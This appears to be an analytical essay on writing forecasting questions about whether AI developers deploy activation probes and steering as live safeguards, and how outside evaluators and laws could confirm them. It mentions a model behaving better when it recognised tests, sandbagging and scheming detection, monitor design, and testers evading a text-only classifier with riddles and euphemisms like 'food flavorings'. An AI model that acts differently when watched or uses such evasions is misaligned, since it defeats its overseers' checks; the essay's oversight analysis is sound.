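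In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a change of direction. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks more or less completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team was disappointed with progress towards this goal and would now work on concrete safety problems, using the simplest methods that worked. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) based the argument for this change partly on an experiment at Anthropic.

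In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on. The method was useful even though the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

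An appendix to the team's post defines a method as "mechanistic" if it uses the model's weights or activations, and as "interpretability" if its purpose is to understand or explain behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability requires both, but the team now describes the scope of its work as "mechanistic OR interpretability". Using a probe to catch misuse qualifies because it reads activations, and reading a model's chain of thought qualifies because it helps to explain behaviour.

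Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They count work as mechanistic only if it engages with a model's internals and establishes causes by intervening on them. An ordinary probe shows only what information can be extracted from the activations. Probing can become mechanistic if researchers then alter the direction the probe found and test the effect. The table compares these standards.

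| Method | Barez and colleagues' criteria | Google DeepMind team's definition | Google DeepMind team's new scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism identified and tested by intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation probe that blocks misuse | No, unless someone also intervenes | No, since the purpose is not to explain | Yes |
| Steering used only to control behaviour | Only if it also tests a causal claim | No, for the same reason | Yes |
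| Reading the chain of thought to explain behaviour | No | No, since it uses only text | Yes |
| Ordinary output classifier | No | No | No |

The disagreement concerns the field's claims and aims as well as its vocabulary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often imply they have found the circuit behind a behaviour when they have shown only that a particular circuit could produce it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to keeping "interp flavored tools" while judging them only by a chosen downstream metric. On that view, researchers could still call their work interpretability after giving up the field's scientific aim.

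The Google DeepMind team says openly that its new approach is not "really mech interp" and that the semantics are unimportant. It also denies changing course to prove itself useful to Google. This is the team's own account, but the Sonnet result is a good reason for the change that is unrelated to appearances.

The choice of term matters to a resolver, however, and other people's summaries tend to lose careful distinctions. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes the same research agenda as using "lightweight interpretability tools (like steering and probing)", although the team had put such uses under "model internals", outside interpretability. The review lists Kramár and Engels among the post's authors. They also wrote the paper on Gemini's probes, so the people whose usage is shifting include some who describe the safeguards.

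Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI starts calling its misalignment monitor an "interpretability monitor", but the monitor still reads only text, including the chain of thought. The new name would be fair by the widest usage of 2025, though wrong by the standard of the 2023 question list, which counted inspecting activations but not watching what a model does. A keyword question opened before the change would move towards YES even though the safeguard was the same and nobody had acted in bad faith.

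Strict usage can cause the opposite error. If a question's author asks about "mechanistic interpretability" and the resolver consults Barez and colleagues, Anthropic's live probe probably doesn't count, since it flags requests without testing any claim about causes. The question's author may have wanted it to count. She can avoid both errors by describing the tool she means, because people disagree about what to call probes and steering but hardly at all about how they work.

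Drift affects the three keywords unequally. Most of the evidence concerns "interpretability" and "mechanistic", while "probe" has kept its technical meaning among researchers.

### Writing for the forecast

There is no known evidence that an AI developer has chosen words in a safety document to influence a forecasting question. A Coinbase executive recited words for bettors, but this shows only that it would be easy for a developer to do something similar.

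Developers would currently gain little by relabelling work to influence these questions. Most of the questions pay out in points or play money, and few people outside forecasting follow them. Developers would have more to gain if journalists or officials began to cite such forecasts as a measure of progress on safety. Real-money markets on the contents of system cards would also create an incentive, since an employee could profit from a single added sentence. Someone designing an indicator for a government should account for these incentives, though the author of a small Manifold question can reasonably ignore them.

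### The pressure to say less

Developers also have reasons to be vague. A detailed description would not interest most readers, and it helps competitors and attackers. Attackers who knew that a classifier read only text could practise disguising theirs. Hiding the type of input is probably less useful than hiding thresholds or the list of blocked topics, because outsiders cannot see a closed model's activations. Anthropic and Google have published a good deal about their probes, which suggests that they do not think revealing the general design is dangerous.

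Even so, most of the known naming problems in the 2026 documents are of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account of their safeguards that leaves out a detector the company describes elsewhere. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they left these out for security, for brevity or by chance, but such an omission could produce a false NO.

False NOs are easier to discover than relabelling, so finding more of them would not show that they are more common. A reader can find an omitted probe by comparing two documents from the same company. To find a renamed text classifier, she would need a description of its input, which a developer that had relabelled it would be unlikely to publish.

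An author can still work out when protection is worthwhile. Suppose she adds a rule that a safeguard counts only if its developer states what it takes as input. Let p be the probability that the event she cares about happens. Let r be the probability that, if it doesn't happen, misleading names alone would make the question resolve YES. Let s be the probability that, if it does happen, her rule makes the question resolve NO because developers disclose too little. If the rule stops every misleading name, and she minds both errors equally, it helps when

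(1 − p) × r > p × s

If an event is 90% likely and s is 20%, the rule causes a false NO with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. It prevents a false YES with probability at most 0.1, even if misleading names were certain, so it causes more errors than it prevents. If the event is 20% likely, the same rule causes a false NO with probability 0.04, and it prevents more errors than it causes once r exceeds 5%.

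Live steering at two developers by the end of 2028 is an event of the second kind. Deliberate relabelling might not raise r to 5% by itself, because a developer would gain little from it. Innocent usage easily could, since it would only take two of the five developers writing about "steering" a model when they mean adding instructions to its prompt.

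## Requiring a stated mechanism and the layers used

The number of real safeguards such a rule rejects depends on how much detail it requires. The question's author can accept any statement that a tool looks inside the model, or require the number of the layer that a probe reads. In both cases the resolver relies on the developer's own description, which may be vague, out of date or false.

### A published definition to start from

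Useful wording exists in a set of 36 AI forecasting questions from February 2026, which opens with *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging by 2027?* (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.) Searches turned up no author for the set. Each question has a background, criteria and ten research subquestions, so someone may have filled in a template or used a language model, though nothing confirms either. An author who borrows the wording should therefore judge it on its merits.

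The second question in the set asks whether a leading Western developer will publish an interpretability method that reliably detects scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while pretending to comply. The criteria define a "mechanism of interpretability" as "techniques that analyze or modify the internal computational structures of a model" to "explain or alter its behavior". The examples include weights, activations, gradients and circuits. The definition contrasts these techniques with "black-box fine-tuning" and methods that rely solely on input-output pairs.

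This question doesn't require production use, so a research paper would be enough for a YES. The next question, also about interpretability, is whether a developer will adopt a policy that makes checks on a model's internal mechanisms a condition of releasing a superintelligent system. Its criteria exclude "secondary use of interpretability tools". A developer could spend years using a probe to screen every conversation for misuse and meet neither set of criteria. The definition therefore needs some testing before anyone applies it to live safeguards.

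The definition does exclude the most obvious false YES. A text classifier works from prompts and responses, and a chain-of-thought monitor also works from text, so neither qualifies, whatever its developer calls it. On its company blog, Method (2026) already uses "Behavioral Interpretability" for analysing inputs and outputs without looking at a model's internals, and describes using it to create guardrails. The definition would reject a guardrail with that name that a keyword count would accept.

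The definition admits almost any probe, even a crude one. *The Story So Far*, a personal reference list on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls linear probes "the dumbest possible technique" and illustrates them with an imaginary three-neuron model. A researcher averages the model's activations across various contexts involving cats and gets, for example, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The probe then measures how closely a new activation points in that direction, so [0.4, 0, 0.175] is a perfect match despite being half as long. The researcher doesn't need to find out why the model represents cats this way. LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML and AI)* defines interpretability by whether people can understand a system's inner workings, and a probe that works well could fail that definition.

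The definition admits crude probes, but this does little harm in the question about scheming, because a method must also reach an AUROC of at least 0.95, or 95% accuracy on a balanced dataset, on kinds of deception absent from its training data. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If an author copies only the definition into a question about adoption, a crude probe qualifies however poorly it performs.

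Four of the definition's phrases would cause further trouble in a question about adoption:

- "A model" could be any model. A separate text classifier has activations of its own, so a linear head on its last layer arguably qualifies. A head on the last layer of the monitored model certainly does.
- Ordinary preference training modifies weights to alter behaviour, and it uses gradients to do so. The exclusion of "black-box fine-tuning" may be there to deal with this, but the definition doesn't explain the term. The author of the invented question wanted to know about reliance on internals *as well as* preference training, so this loophole would defeat her purpose.
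- "Solely" lets in any system that combines text with internals, even if the internal part contributes almost nothing.
- "Explain or alter its behavior" could exclude a probe for misuse. Such a probe flags a request without explaining the model's behaviour, and blocking the answer afterwards changes what the user sees rather than how the model computes it.

The last phrase is a problem even in the question it was written for, because a probe that detects scheming doesn't necessarily explain it. A sensible resolver would overlook this, but the question's author can avoid the dispute by leaving out the purpose.

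### A clause in four parts

A question about benchtop DNA synthesisers in the 2026 set offers a better pattern for a mechanism clause. The question is whether anyone will show that users can bypass a synthesiser's safety screening. The device must be on sale to outside customers and have a built-in system intended to check requested sequences against a database of hazardous pathogens and block the synthesis of any that match. These criteria specify the input, the machine, the action that follows and the setting, so it doesn't matter what the manufacturer calls the screening.

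A clause for the invented question can specify the same four things:

*A safeguard counts if its developer states that part of it takes as input, or overwrites, activations of the model serving the user, in the same pass that serves that user; that the result can block, pause, replace or redirect the response, or trigger a further check that can; and that this happens on ordinary users' traffic. The name of the safeguard does not matter.*

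The wording "takes as input, or overwrites" covers probes and activation steering but not steering by prompt. Activation steering directly meets the condition about the result, because overwriting the activations replaces the response the model would otherwise have given. An author who cares about only one of these tools should delete the other verb. Otherwise probes, which are already in use, would resolve a question meant to track steering before anyone adopted it.

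The words about the model and the pass exclude a separate classifier's own activations and a second call asking the same model to judge the conversation. The condition about action excludes tools that only keep a record. "Ordinary users' traffic" excludes audits, training runs and work by the developer's employees.

Requiring "all traffic" would be a mistake, because it would exclude OpenAI's activation classifiers if OpenAI reserves them for higher-risk cases. Another question in the set asks whether a developer will require security clearances for all employees with access to unreleased model weights, and a rule covering most of them would not count. That strictness makes sense for a question about a blanket policy. An author who wants a minimum share of traffic should first check that developers publish the share.

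The table applies the clause to systems discussed earlier.

| System | Input | Action | Traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber probe, Fable 5 card | Claude's activations | Sends suspicious exchanges to another classifier | All users' traffic | Counts, if "Claude" is the model serving the user |
| OpenAI's activation classifiers, Astra card | Activations of the model writing the response | Pause the response for a check | Users' conversations | Counts |
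| Google's Gemini probes | Activations of the monitored model | A "misuse mitigation", not described further for the live system | User-facing Gemini | Counts on a natural reading |
| Anthropic's shadow deployment | Activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None, as it only recorded results | Real traffic | Does not count |
| Anthropic's emotion probes | Activations of the model under study | None | None | Does not count |
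| Output classifier renamed "safety probe" | Text | Blocks responses | All users' traffic | Does not count |

Google's entry needs some interpretation. Kramár and colleagues define misuse mitigations as techniques that "prevent malicious users" from carrying out attacks, but they describe monitoring as an attempt to detect harmful requests. In their general set-up, when a score exceeds a threshold, the developer "can run a misuse mitigation" instead of letting the model continue. They call the live tools "misuse mitigation probes", so presumably some action follows, but it could be anything from blocking the response to reviewing the account later. A question writer can prevent a dispute by accepting any tool that the developer reports deploying as a mitigation, or by requiring an action during the conversation.

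The resolver should apply the clause to the developer's own words, because summaries tend to simplify them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of January's research papers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed "probe-first cascades", in which a classifier that uses little compute passes its uncertain or suspicious cases to one that uses more. But in the developers' own papers, Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade only in experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues describe theirs as a shadow deployment.

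The clause also needs a rule for combining documents, since Anthropic's later account of its cyber safeguards would satisfy it only when read with the system card. It should let a resolver combine two documents by the same developer if they clearly describe the same safeguard. Without that condition, a resolver might take the mechanism from a research paper and the evidence of live use from a press release about something else.

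### Would anything change without the internal signal?

A probe can satisfy the whole clause without affecting any outcome. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a language model decides only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. If a developer set the lower threshold below every possible score and the upper one above every possible score, the language model would decide every case. The probe would still take activations from the serving pass, and its score would still lead to a further check, but any other score would lead to the same check.

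A reliance test catches this. A safeguard passes only if removing the internal signal would change its decisions. In the imagined cascade it would not, so the safeguard fails.

The test is harder to apply to a weighted ensemble. Anthropic's January system gives the probe's logit p a weight of 0.55 and the text classifier's logit c a weight of 0.45. For simplicity, suppose it blocks an exchange when the total is above 0. If the text classifier gives −2 and the probe gives 3, the total is

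0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−2) = 0.75

and the system blocks an exchange that the text classifier alone would have let through. More generally, when c is negative, the probe overrules the text classifier if

p > (0.45/0.55) × |c| ≈ 0.82 × |c|

The system therefore passes the test if the two classifiers sometimes disagree this strongly. Some such disagreements are likely, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the classifiers' signals were complementary.

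A probe added only for show might also pass. With a weight of 0.01, its logit would have to be more than 99 times as large as the text classifier's to change the decision. This could still happen occasionally, when the text classifier's logit is very close to 0. If one changed decision is enough, the probe counts. A question author who wants to exclude it has to require that the probe change a minimum share of decisions.

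That share should be a share of blocked exchanges. Suppose a system blocks 500 exchanges in a million, the rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment, and a version without the probe also blocks 500, of which 400 are the same. Without the probe, the system would have let through 100 of the 500 exchanges it blocked, so a fifth of its blocks depend on the probe. As a share of all exchanges, the difference would seem negligible, because only 200 decisions in a million, or 0.02%, would change.

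"Removed" is also ambiguous, because the probe in Anthropic's design determines which exchanges go to the text classifier. If engineers disconnected the probe and changed nothing else, the text classifier would receive no exchanges and the system would block nothing. If they instead sent every exchange to the text classifier, it would handle about 18 times as many (1/0.055), but most decisions would stay the same because most traffic is harmless and both classifiers would clear it. In that case, the system relies on the probe mainly to save money.

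The savings are large. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the version with two text classifiers, the smaller one accounted for about 77% of the cost because it screened all traffic, and it sent about 10% on to the larger one. A probe makes that first stage nearly free. It also sent on only 5.5% of traffic, so the remaining cost should be roughly

0.23 × (5.5/10) ≈ 0.13

of the original, which is close to the eighth that they report. In Google's experiments, the cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost roughly a fiftieth as much to run as Flash alone, as well as having a lower error.

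The writer of the invented question should ask what happens if the signal disappears and nothing replaces it, because she wants to know what the safety of deployed models relies on. A text-only replacement that a developer could have built isn't part of the deployed system. Someone who instead wants to know whether activations contain information that text lacks should specify the text-only replacement in the question.

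Developers rarely publish enough to calculate a share of changed decisions, so a workable reliance clause has to settle for a description of the probe's role:

*The developer's description must make clear that a different internal signal would, in some exchanges, lead to a different action.*

Anthropic's Fable 5 card passes because the probe determines which exchanges receive a second check and the final decision uses both results. OpenAI's Astra card passes because certain activation patterns pause the response. "Probes are among the signals our safety systems consider" fails because it doesn't specify whether the signal ever affects anything. A probe with a 1% weight will still pass under this clause if the developer describes its role without giving the weight.

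### What naming a layer proves

Some authors may want developers to name the layers as well, because a claim about layers is specific enough to be false. Hardly anything could contradict "we use advanced interpretability techniques", but "Our classifier reads layer 30 of the model serving the user" is false if the classifier reads text or layer 20 instead, and any engineer who has worked on the system would know.

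The words "of the model serving the user" matter more than the number, because without them the developer of a text classifier could satisfy the clause by naming one of the classifier's own layers.

A complete disclosure of the mechanism and layers doesn't show that the tool is live. In the documents discussed so far, the most specific statements about layers all concern research or audits, as with the autoencoder for Mythos Preview. A clause that requires the layers to be stated, but doesn't also require live use, would therefore tend to select research and audit tools instead of live ones.

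Naming the layer also doesn't show that the tool works. The 2026 question set cites research in which linear probes detected sandbagging with an AUROC of 96% to 99.9% in models instructed to sandbag. It also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that performance "significantly deteriorated" with larger models and more complex tasks. A developer could name the layer just as precisely in either case. According to the set, such probes may detect the instruction to sandbag instead of the model's own reasoning, so knowing the layer wouldn't explain what the probe had found there.

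Adding a published accuracy score to the requirements would help less than it seems, because a method with an impressive score can still be a poor safeguard. The question set treats an AUROC of 0.95 as reliable detection. If scores for harmful and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal spread, that AUROC puts their averages about 2.33 standard deviations apart. A live safeguard that falsely flags only 0.05% of harmless exchanges needs a threshold 3.29 standard deviations above the harmless average. This threshold is 0.96 standard deviations above the harmful average, so the safeguard would catch only about 17% of harmful exchanges.

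### Three strengths of layer clause

A question's author can require the exact layer number, a statement that the tool reads an intermediate layer of the monitored model, or just a statement that it reads the model's activations. The table shows which of the three developers' accounts of their live probes meet each requirement.

| Requirement | Google, Gemini | Anthropic, Fable 5 | OpenAI, Astra |
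|---|---|---|---|
| Exact layer number | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "Intermediate layer of the monitored model" | Passes only if the experiments describe the live probe | Fails | Fails |
| Any statement that it reads the monitored model's activations | Passes | Passes, if "Claude" is the model serving the user | Passes |

A question that required an exact layer number would reject the Gemini deployment, because Kramár and colleagues say only that their experiments used a middle layer and don't specify a layer for the deployment. It would resolve NO on the current evidence, although three developers report live probes.

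The resolver would learn little from the layer number anyway. Engineers may start counting at 0 or 1, and layer 30 is in the middle of one model and at the end of another, so she would also need the total number of layers. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately for each model, so the number could become outdated with the next release. There may also be no single layer number, because a probe can read several layers. Cunningham and colleagues' notation allows either one layer or a list of layers whose activations they join.

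None of the three developers has published the number, so by the same arithmetic as for relabelling, a publication rate much above 63% is hard to believe. Even at 63%, two developers with live probes would both publish only about 40% of the time (0.63²), so the requirement would cause a false NO the other 60% of the time. Developers will have more chances to publish in new cards before the end of 2028, but they have shown little sign so far that they intend to.

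Requiring an intermediate layer excludes a head on the monitored model's last layer. It also excludes a safeguard that uses the model's next-word probabilities, which come almost directly from the last layer and which some people would call output. To avoid rejecting a probe on all layers, the question's author should write "at least one layer before the last". The distinction may not be worth drawing, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stated which layers its live safeguard uses. The requirement also wouldn't exclude retrained last layers, because they branch off from the monitored model before its own last layer.

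For probes, the weakest requirement is usually enough, and the four-part clause already contains it. For steering, the developer should also have to state that its method changes activations between layers, because "we steer the model" might describe an instruction in the prompt. The resolver can then identify the kind of method without knowing the layer number.

### What the disclosure costs

Developers have some reason to keep mechanisms secret. In Anthropic's older system, the output classifier saw the response without the prompt. Testers got past it by having the model write in riddles or call chemicals "food flavorings", which made the response look harmless on its own. Knowing what the classifier could see would have helped an attacker find this method. However, such attacks can also make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that split up the request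 and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

Naming a layer probably gives away less if the model is closed than if its weights are public. With public weights, an attacker could train a similar probe on the named layer and search for prompts that it misses, so the developer would have a better reason to refuse. Anthropic has published even the weights in its ensemble but not the production layers, so it evidently sees some difference between the two kinds of detail or had no reason to include the layers.

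A refusal produces a false NO. Suppose the event is 50% likely and requiring an exact layer number would cause a false NO in 60% of the cases where the event happens. By the inequality for disclosure rules, the requirement then prevents more errors than it causes only if misleading descriptions would otherwise produce a false YES in more than 60% of the cases where the event doesn't happen. A rate that high is hard to believe when the weaker clause already requires the developer to state whose activations the tool reads. The weaker clause could also produce a false NO, but so far all three live systems have satisfied it, at least on a natural reading.

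Publishing the clause also creates a risk, because a developer can copy its wording into a system card. The copied wording would be a factual claim rather than just a keyword, so a lawyer or engineer might refuse to approve it if it were untrue. But a developer could make it true with little effort. A linear probe takes very little computation to run, and the averaging method in *The Story So Far* needs only some example texts. The developer could add a crude probe to an existing text classifier and describe it accurately. The reliance clause makes this less attractive, because the probe would have to affect real decisions, and a bad one would block legitimate users.

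### Which false YES resolutions remain possible

The table shows which misleading cases each clause excludes. The layer clause here requires only an intermediate layer of the monitored model.

| Case | Published definition | Four-part clause | Four-part and reliance clauses | Layer clause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier called a "probe", input stated truthfully | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
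| Separate classifier's own activations | May get through | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ordinary training that changes weights | May get through | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Probe used only in research or an audit | Gets through | Excluded | Excluded | Gets through |
| Silent trial on real traffic | Gets through | Excluded | Excluded | Gets through |
| Live probe that never affects a decision | Gets through | May get through | Excluded | Gets through |
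| Live probe with a tiny weight, weight not stated | Gets through | Gets through | May get through | Gets through |
| False description of a text classifier | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |

The table omits citations, plans and everyday uses of "probe" because none of them describes a tool in use. An author still has to require that the developer's description show that a tool qualifies. If a card mentions a "safety probe" but never states its input, the safeguard should not count under any of these clauses, even though it may well be real.

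The last row describes the one problem that better wording can't fix. A developer can satisfy every clause by falsely stating that its text classifier reads activations and making up whatever details the question's author requires, including a layer number. A true description can also become false without anyone noticing if the developer replaces the probe a month after publishing the card and doesn't update the text.

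## Requiring confirmation by a third party

To catch a false or outdated description, someone outside the company has to compare it with the running system. A question's author can require this with a confirmation clause, under which a safeguard counts only if an independent organisation has checked how it works. Most outside scrutiny of AI developers could not settle whether a classifier reads activations, so the clause has to specify what the organisation must have seen.

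### What an outsider would have to see

Suppose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, wants to confirm that a probe screens Claude Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse. The source code would show whether the program that runs the model sends vectors from the model's layers to the classifier or sends it only text.

Companies keep a lot of code that they don't run, so METR would also need the settings that determine which version is running, for which users, and what happens when a score is high. A silent trial and a live safeguard could use identical code and differ in one setting. Logs of past exchanges would show whether a high score ever stopped anything.

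METR could also check the logs by running a few hundred logged exchanges through the model again, computing the probe's scores from the activations and comparing them with the logged scores. The scores should agree, apart from small numerical differences between runs. A text classifier would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers, even if Anthropic had trained the probe to imitate it. But the scores would match about as well if the probe had run overnight on a copy of the model. To rule that out, METR would need the times in the log, which should show that the score came before the system released or blocked the text.

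Steering needs a different check because it produces no score to log. An inspector would look for the code that adds a vector between two layers, then run the same prompt with and without that code and compare the activations in the later layers.

The table orders kinds of confirmation from weakest to strongest.

| What the outsider does | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
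| Repeats the developer's claim | That the developer made the claim | Whether it is true |
| Tests the safeguard from outside | How many attacks it stops and how many legitimate requests it blocks | What it takes as input |
| Interviews staff or reads internal documents | What the engineers believe they built | Whether the running system matches |
| Inspects code, configuration and logs | What the system takes as input and whether it acts on the result | Whether the developer changes it later |

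A newspaper article about a system card belongs in the top row regardless of the newspaper's quality, and ten such articles still rest on one claim. Interviews are better evidence because an outsider can ask follow-up questions. An engineer who built a text classifier could, without lying, write a system card that doesn't mention the classifier's input, but could hardly avoid the subject if an interviewer asked about it directly.

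### Why testing from outside is not enough

Testers who attack a safeguard from outside, which is known as red teaming, send it prompts and record what gets through. Suppose 1.4% of their attacks succeed. That is about the share that got past the all-layer probe in Cunningham and colleagues' research, and the larger text classifier's result was only slightly better. The testers would therefore have been about as likely to see 1.4% with either kind of safeguard. By Bayes' rule,

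odds of a probe after the test = odds before × (chance of this result with a probe ÷ chance of this result with a text classifier)

When the two chances are nearly equal, the odds hardly change. A tester who thought there was a 60% chance of a probe should still put it at about 60% afterwards.

The pattern of mistakes is a little more informative, since the probe and the text classifiers ranked attacks differently. But two text classifiers with different training data would also make different mistakes. The delay before a response is another clue, but ordinary network delays could hide the difference. Testers could measure how much the safeguard helps if the developer let them switch it off, but they would have to take the developer's word for what the switch disconnected.

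A resolver could easily mistake testing for confirmation. In their acknowledgements, Cunningham and colleagues thank two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), and a research nonprofit, FAR.AI, for attacking different versions of the system. Their names lend the paper credibility, but Anthropic wrote the acknowledgement and doesn't say in it that anyone inspected the mechanism. Only the last of the four systems compared in the paper contains a probe. Cunningham and colleagues don't specify who attacked which version, so one or more of the three organizations may never have tested a probe.

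The testing was still useful for its own purpose. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most questions in a field, against the version with two text classifiers. No participant in the programme had got that version to answer all the target questions with a single attack.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly against relying on tests of a finished model. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of scheming, says many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover all deployments, which nobody could learn by sending prompts to one product.

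### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The companies have since carried this out rather differently.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

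It is unclear whether METR could inspect a probe under these terms. The NDTV version lists model architecture as still off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists it among the details that Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. METR may be unable to trace a probe's input if it can't see the architecture. If it can see the architecture but not publish it, it could still confirm that the probe reads the model's activations, which is all a resolver needs, without naming the layers.

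Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. That review could cover the safeguards against such weapons, but SecureBio needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. That access would be enough to check an activation classifier. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", so none of the four assessors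 will initially focus on safeguards on users' conversations.

Apollo Research comes fairly close to meeting this requirement. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. They may well examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, which starts with activation classifiers. Confirmation of that system would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the classifiers are deployed for users.

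METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to assess a monitor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the most relevant skills. It plans to publish some findings, but it will analyse model internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

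Although Apollo's access is described as "employee-like", Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a safeguard reads activations, Apollo can either publish OpenAI's attestation, which repeats the developer's claim in a more formal document, or find the evidence in the code. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that.

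OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it is less than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

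### Audits and powers created by law

Illinois has the most promising law for a question that closes at the end of 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Illinois as the only state that requires independent audits of large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, starting January 1, 2028.

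The auditor checks whether a developer has published the required framework for managing catastrophic risks and followed it. The audit provisions don't mention classifiers or activations, but if OpenAI wrote in its framework that activation classifiers screen conversations about biological weapons, the auditor would have a reason to check that they exist. If OpenAI promised only "appropriate mitigations", the auditor could find it compliant without looking at any classifier's input.

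The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The audit covers the whole section, so an auditor could reasonably compare the description in a system card with the running system. But the Act doesn't clearly require this, and the report needs only to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied".

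Whether the audit would cover a probe also depends on the kind of misuse the probe detects. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The audit would therefore cover a probe that detects requests for help with those weapons, but it might not cover Anthropic's Fable 5 probe, which screens for harmful cyber requests.

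Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a copy. It may redact trade secrets and information that affects security, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. However, a developer that hires its auditor in the autumn of 2028 may not have a report by the end of that year.

California's new registry of AI auditors comes too late for the invented question, which closes on December 31, 2028. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed AB 1405, which creates the registry, together with SB 813, which covers how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. In the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry and the duty to register start by January 1, 2029. Earlier drafts used 2027, so an author who copied the date from an old version would wrongly expect two years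 of registered audits before the question closes. The law also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's report, which goes to the audited company.

The EU's AI Office has stronger formal powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. But it has to open an evaluation first, and confidentiality rules in Article 78 protect what officials obtain. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describe their safety mitigations in reports to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The UK AI Security Institute has no comparable legal power and relies on agreements with developers for access.

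The White House accord of September 2026 is even vaguer. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes it as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Neither description includes a commitment to examine how a safeguard works or to publish the result.

Lawsuits could also make internal documents public. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over incidents involving a loss of control, but it is hard to guess whether any filing will describe a classifier's input.

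| Possible confirmer | Could it cover a live safeguard's mechanism? | What would become public |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, unless limits on architecture prevent it | METR's report, with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Possibly, for chemical and biological misuse | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | It may have the access, but its subject is training and internal use | Two reports, with redactions |
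| Auditors in Illinois | Yes, if they check a specific claim about the mechanism | A summary and a redacted report |
| Registered auditors in California | Not before 2029 | Nothing that the law requires |
| EU AI Office | Yes, if it opens an evaluation | Possibly very little |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not specified | Not specified |

### Who pays, who chooses and who edits

Both companies choose their own assessors, and developers will do the same under the Illinois Act, so a developer could pick an undemanding one. The Act limits this risk by forbidding the developer and the assessor from having a financial interest in each other, and by forbidding payment that depends on the audit's results.

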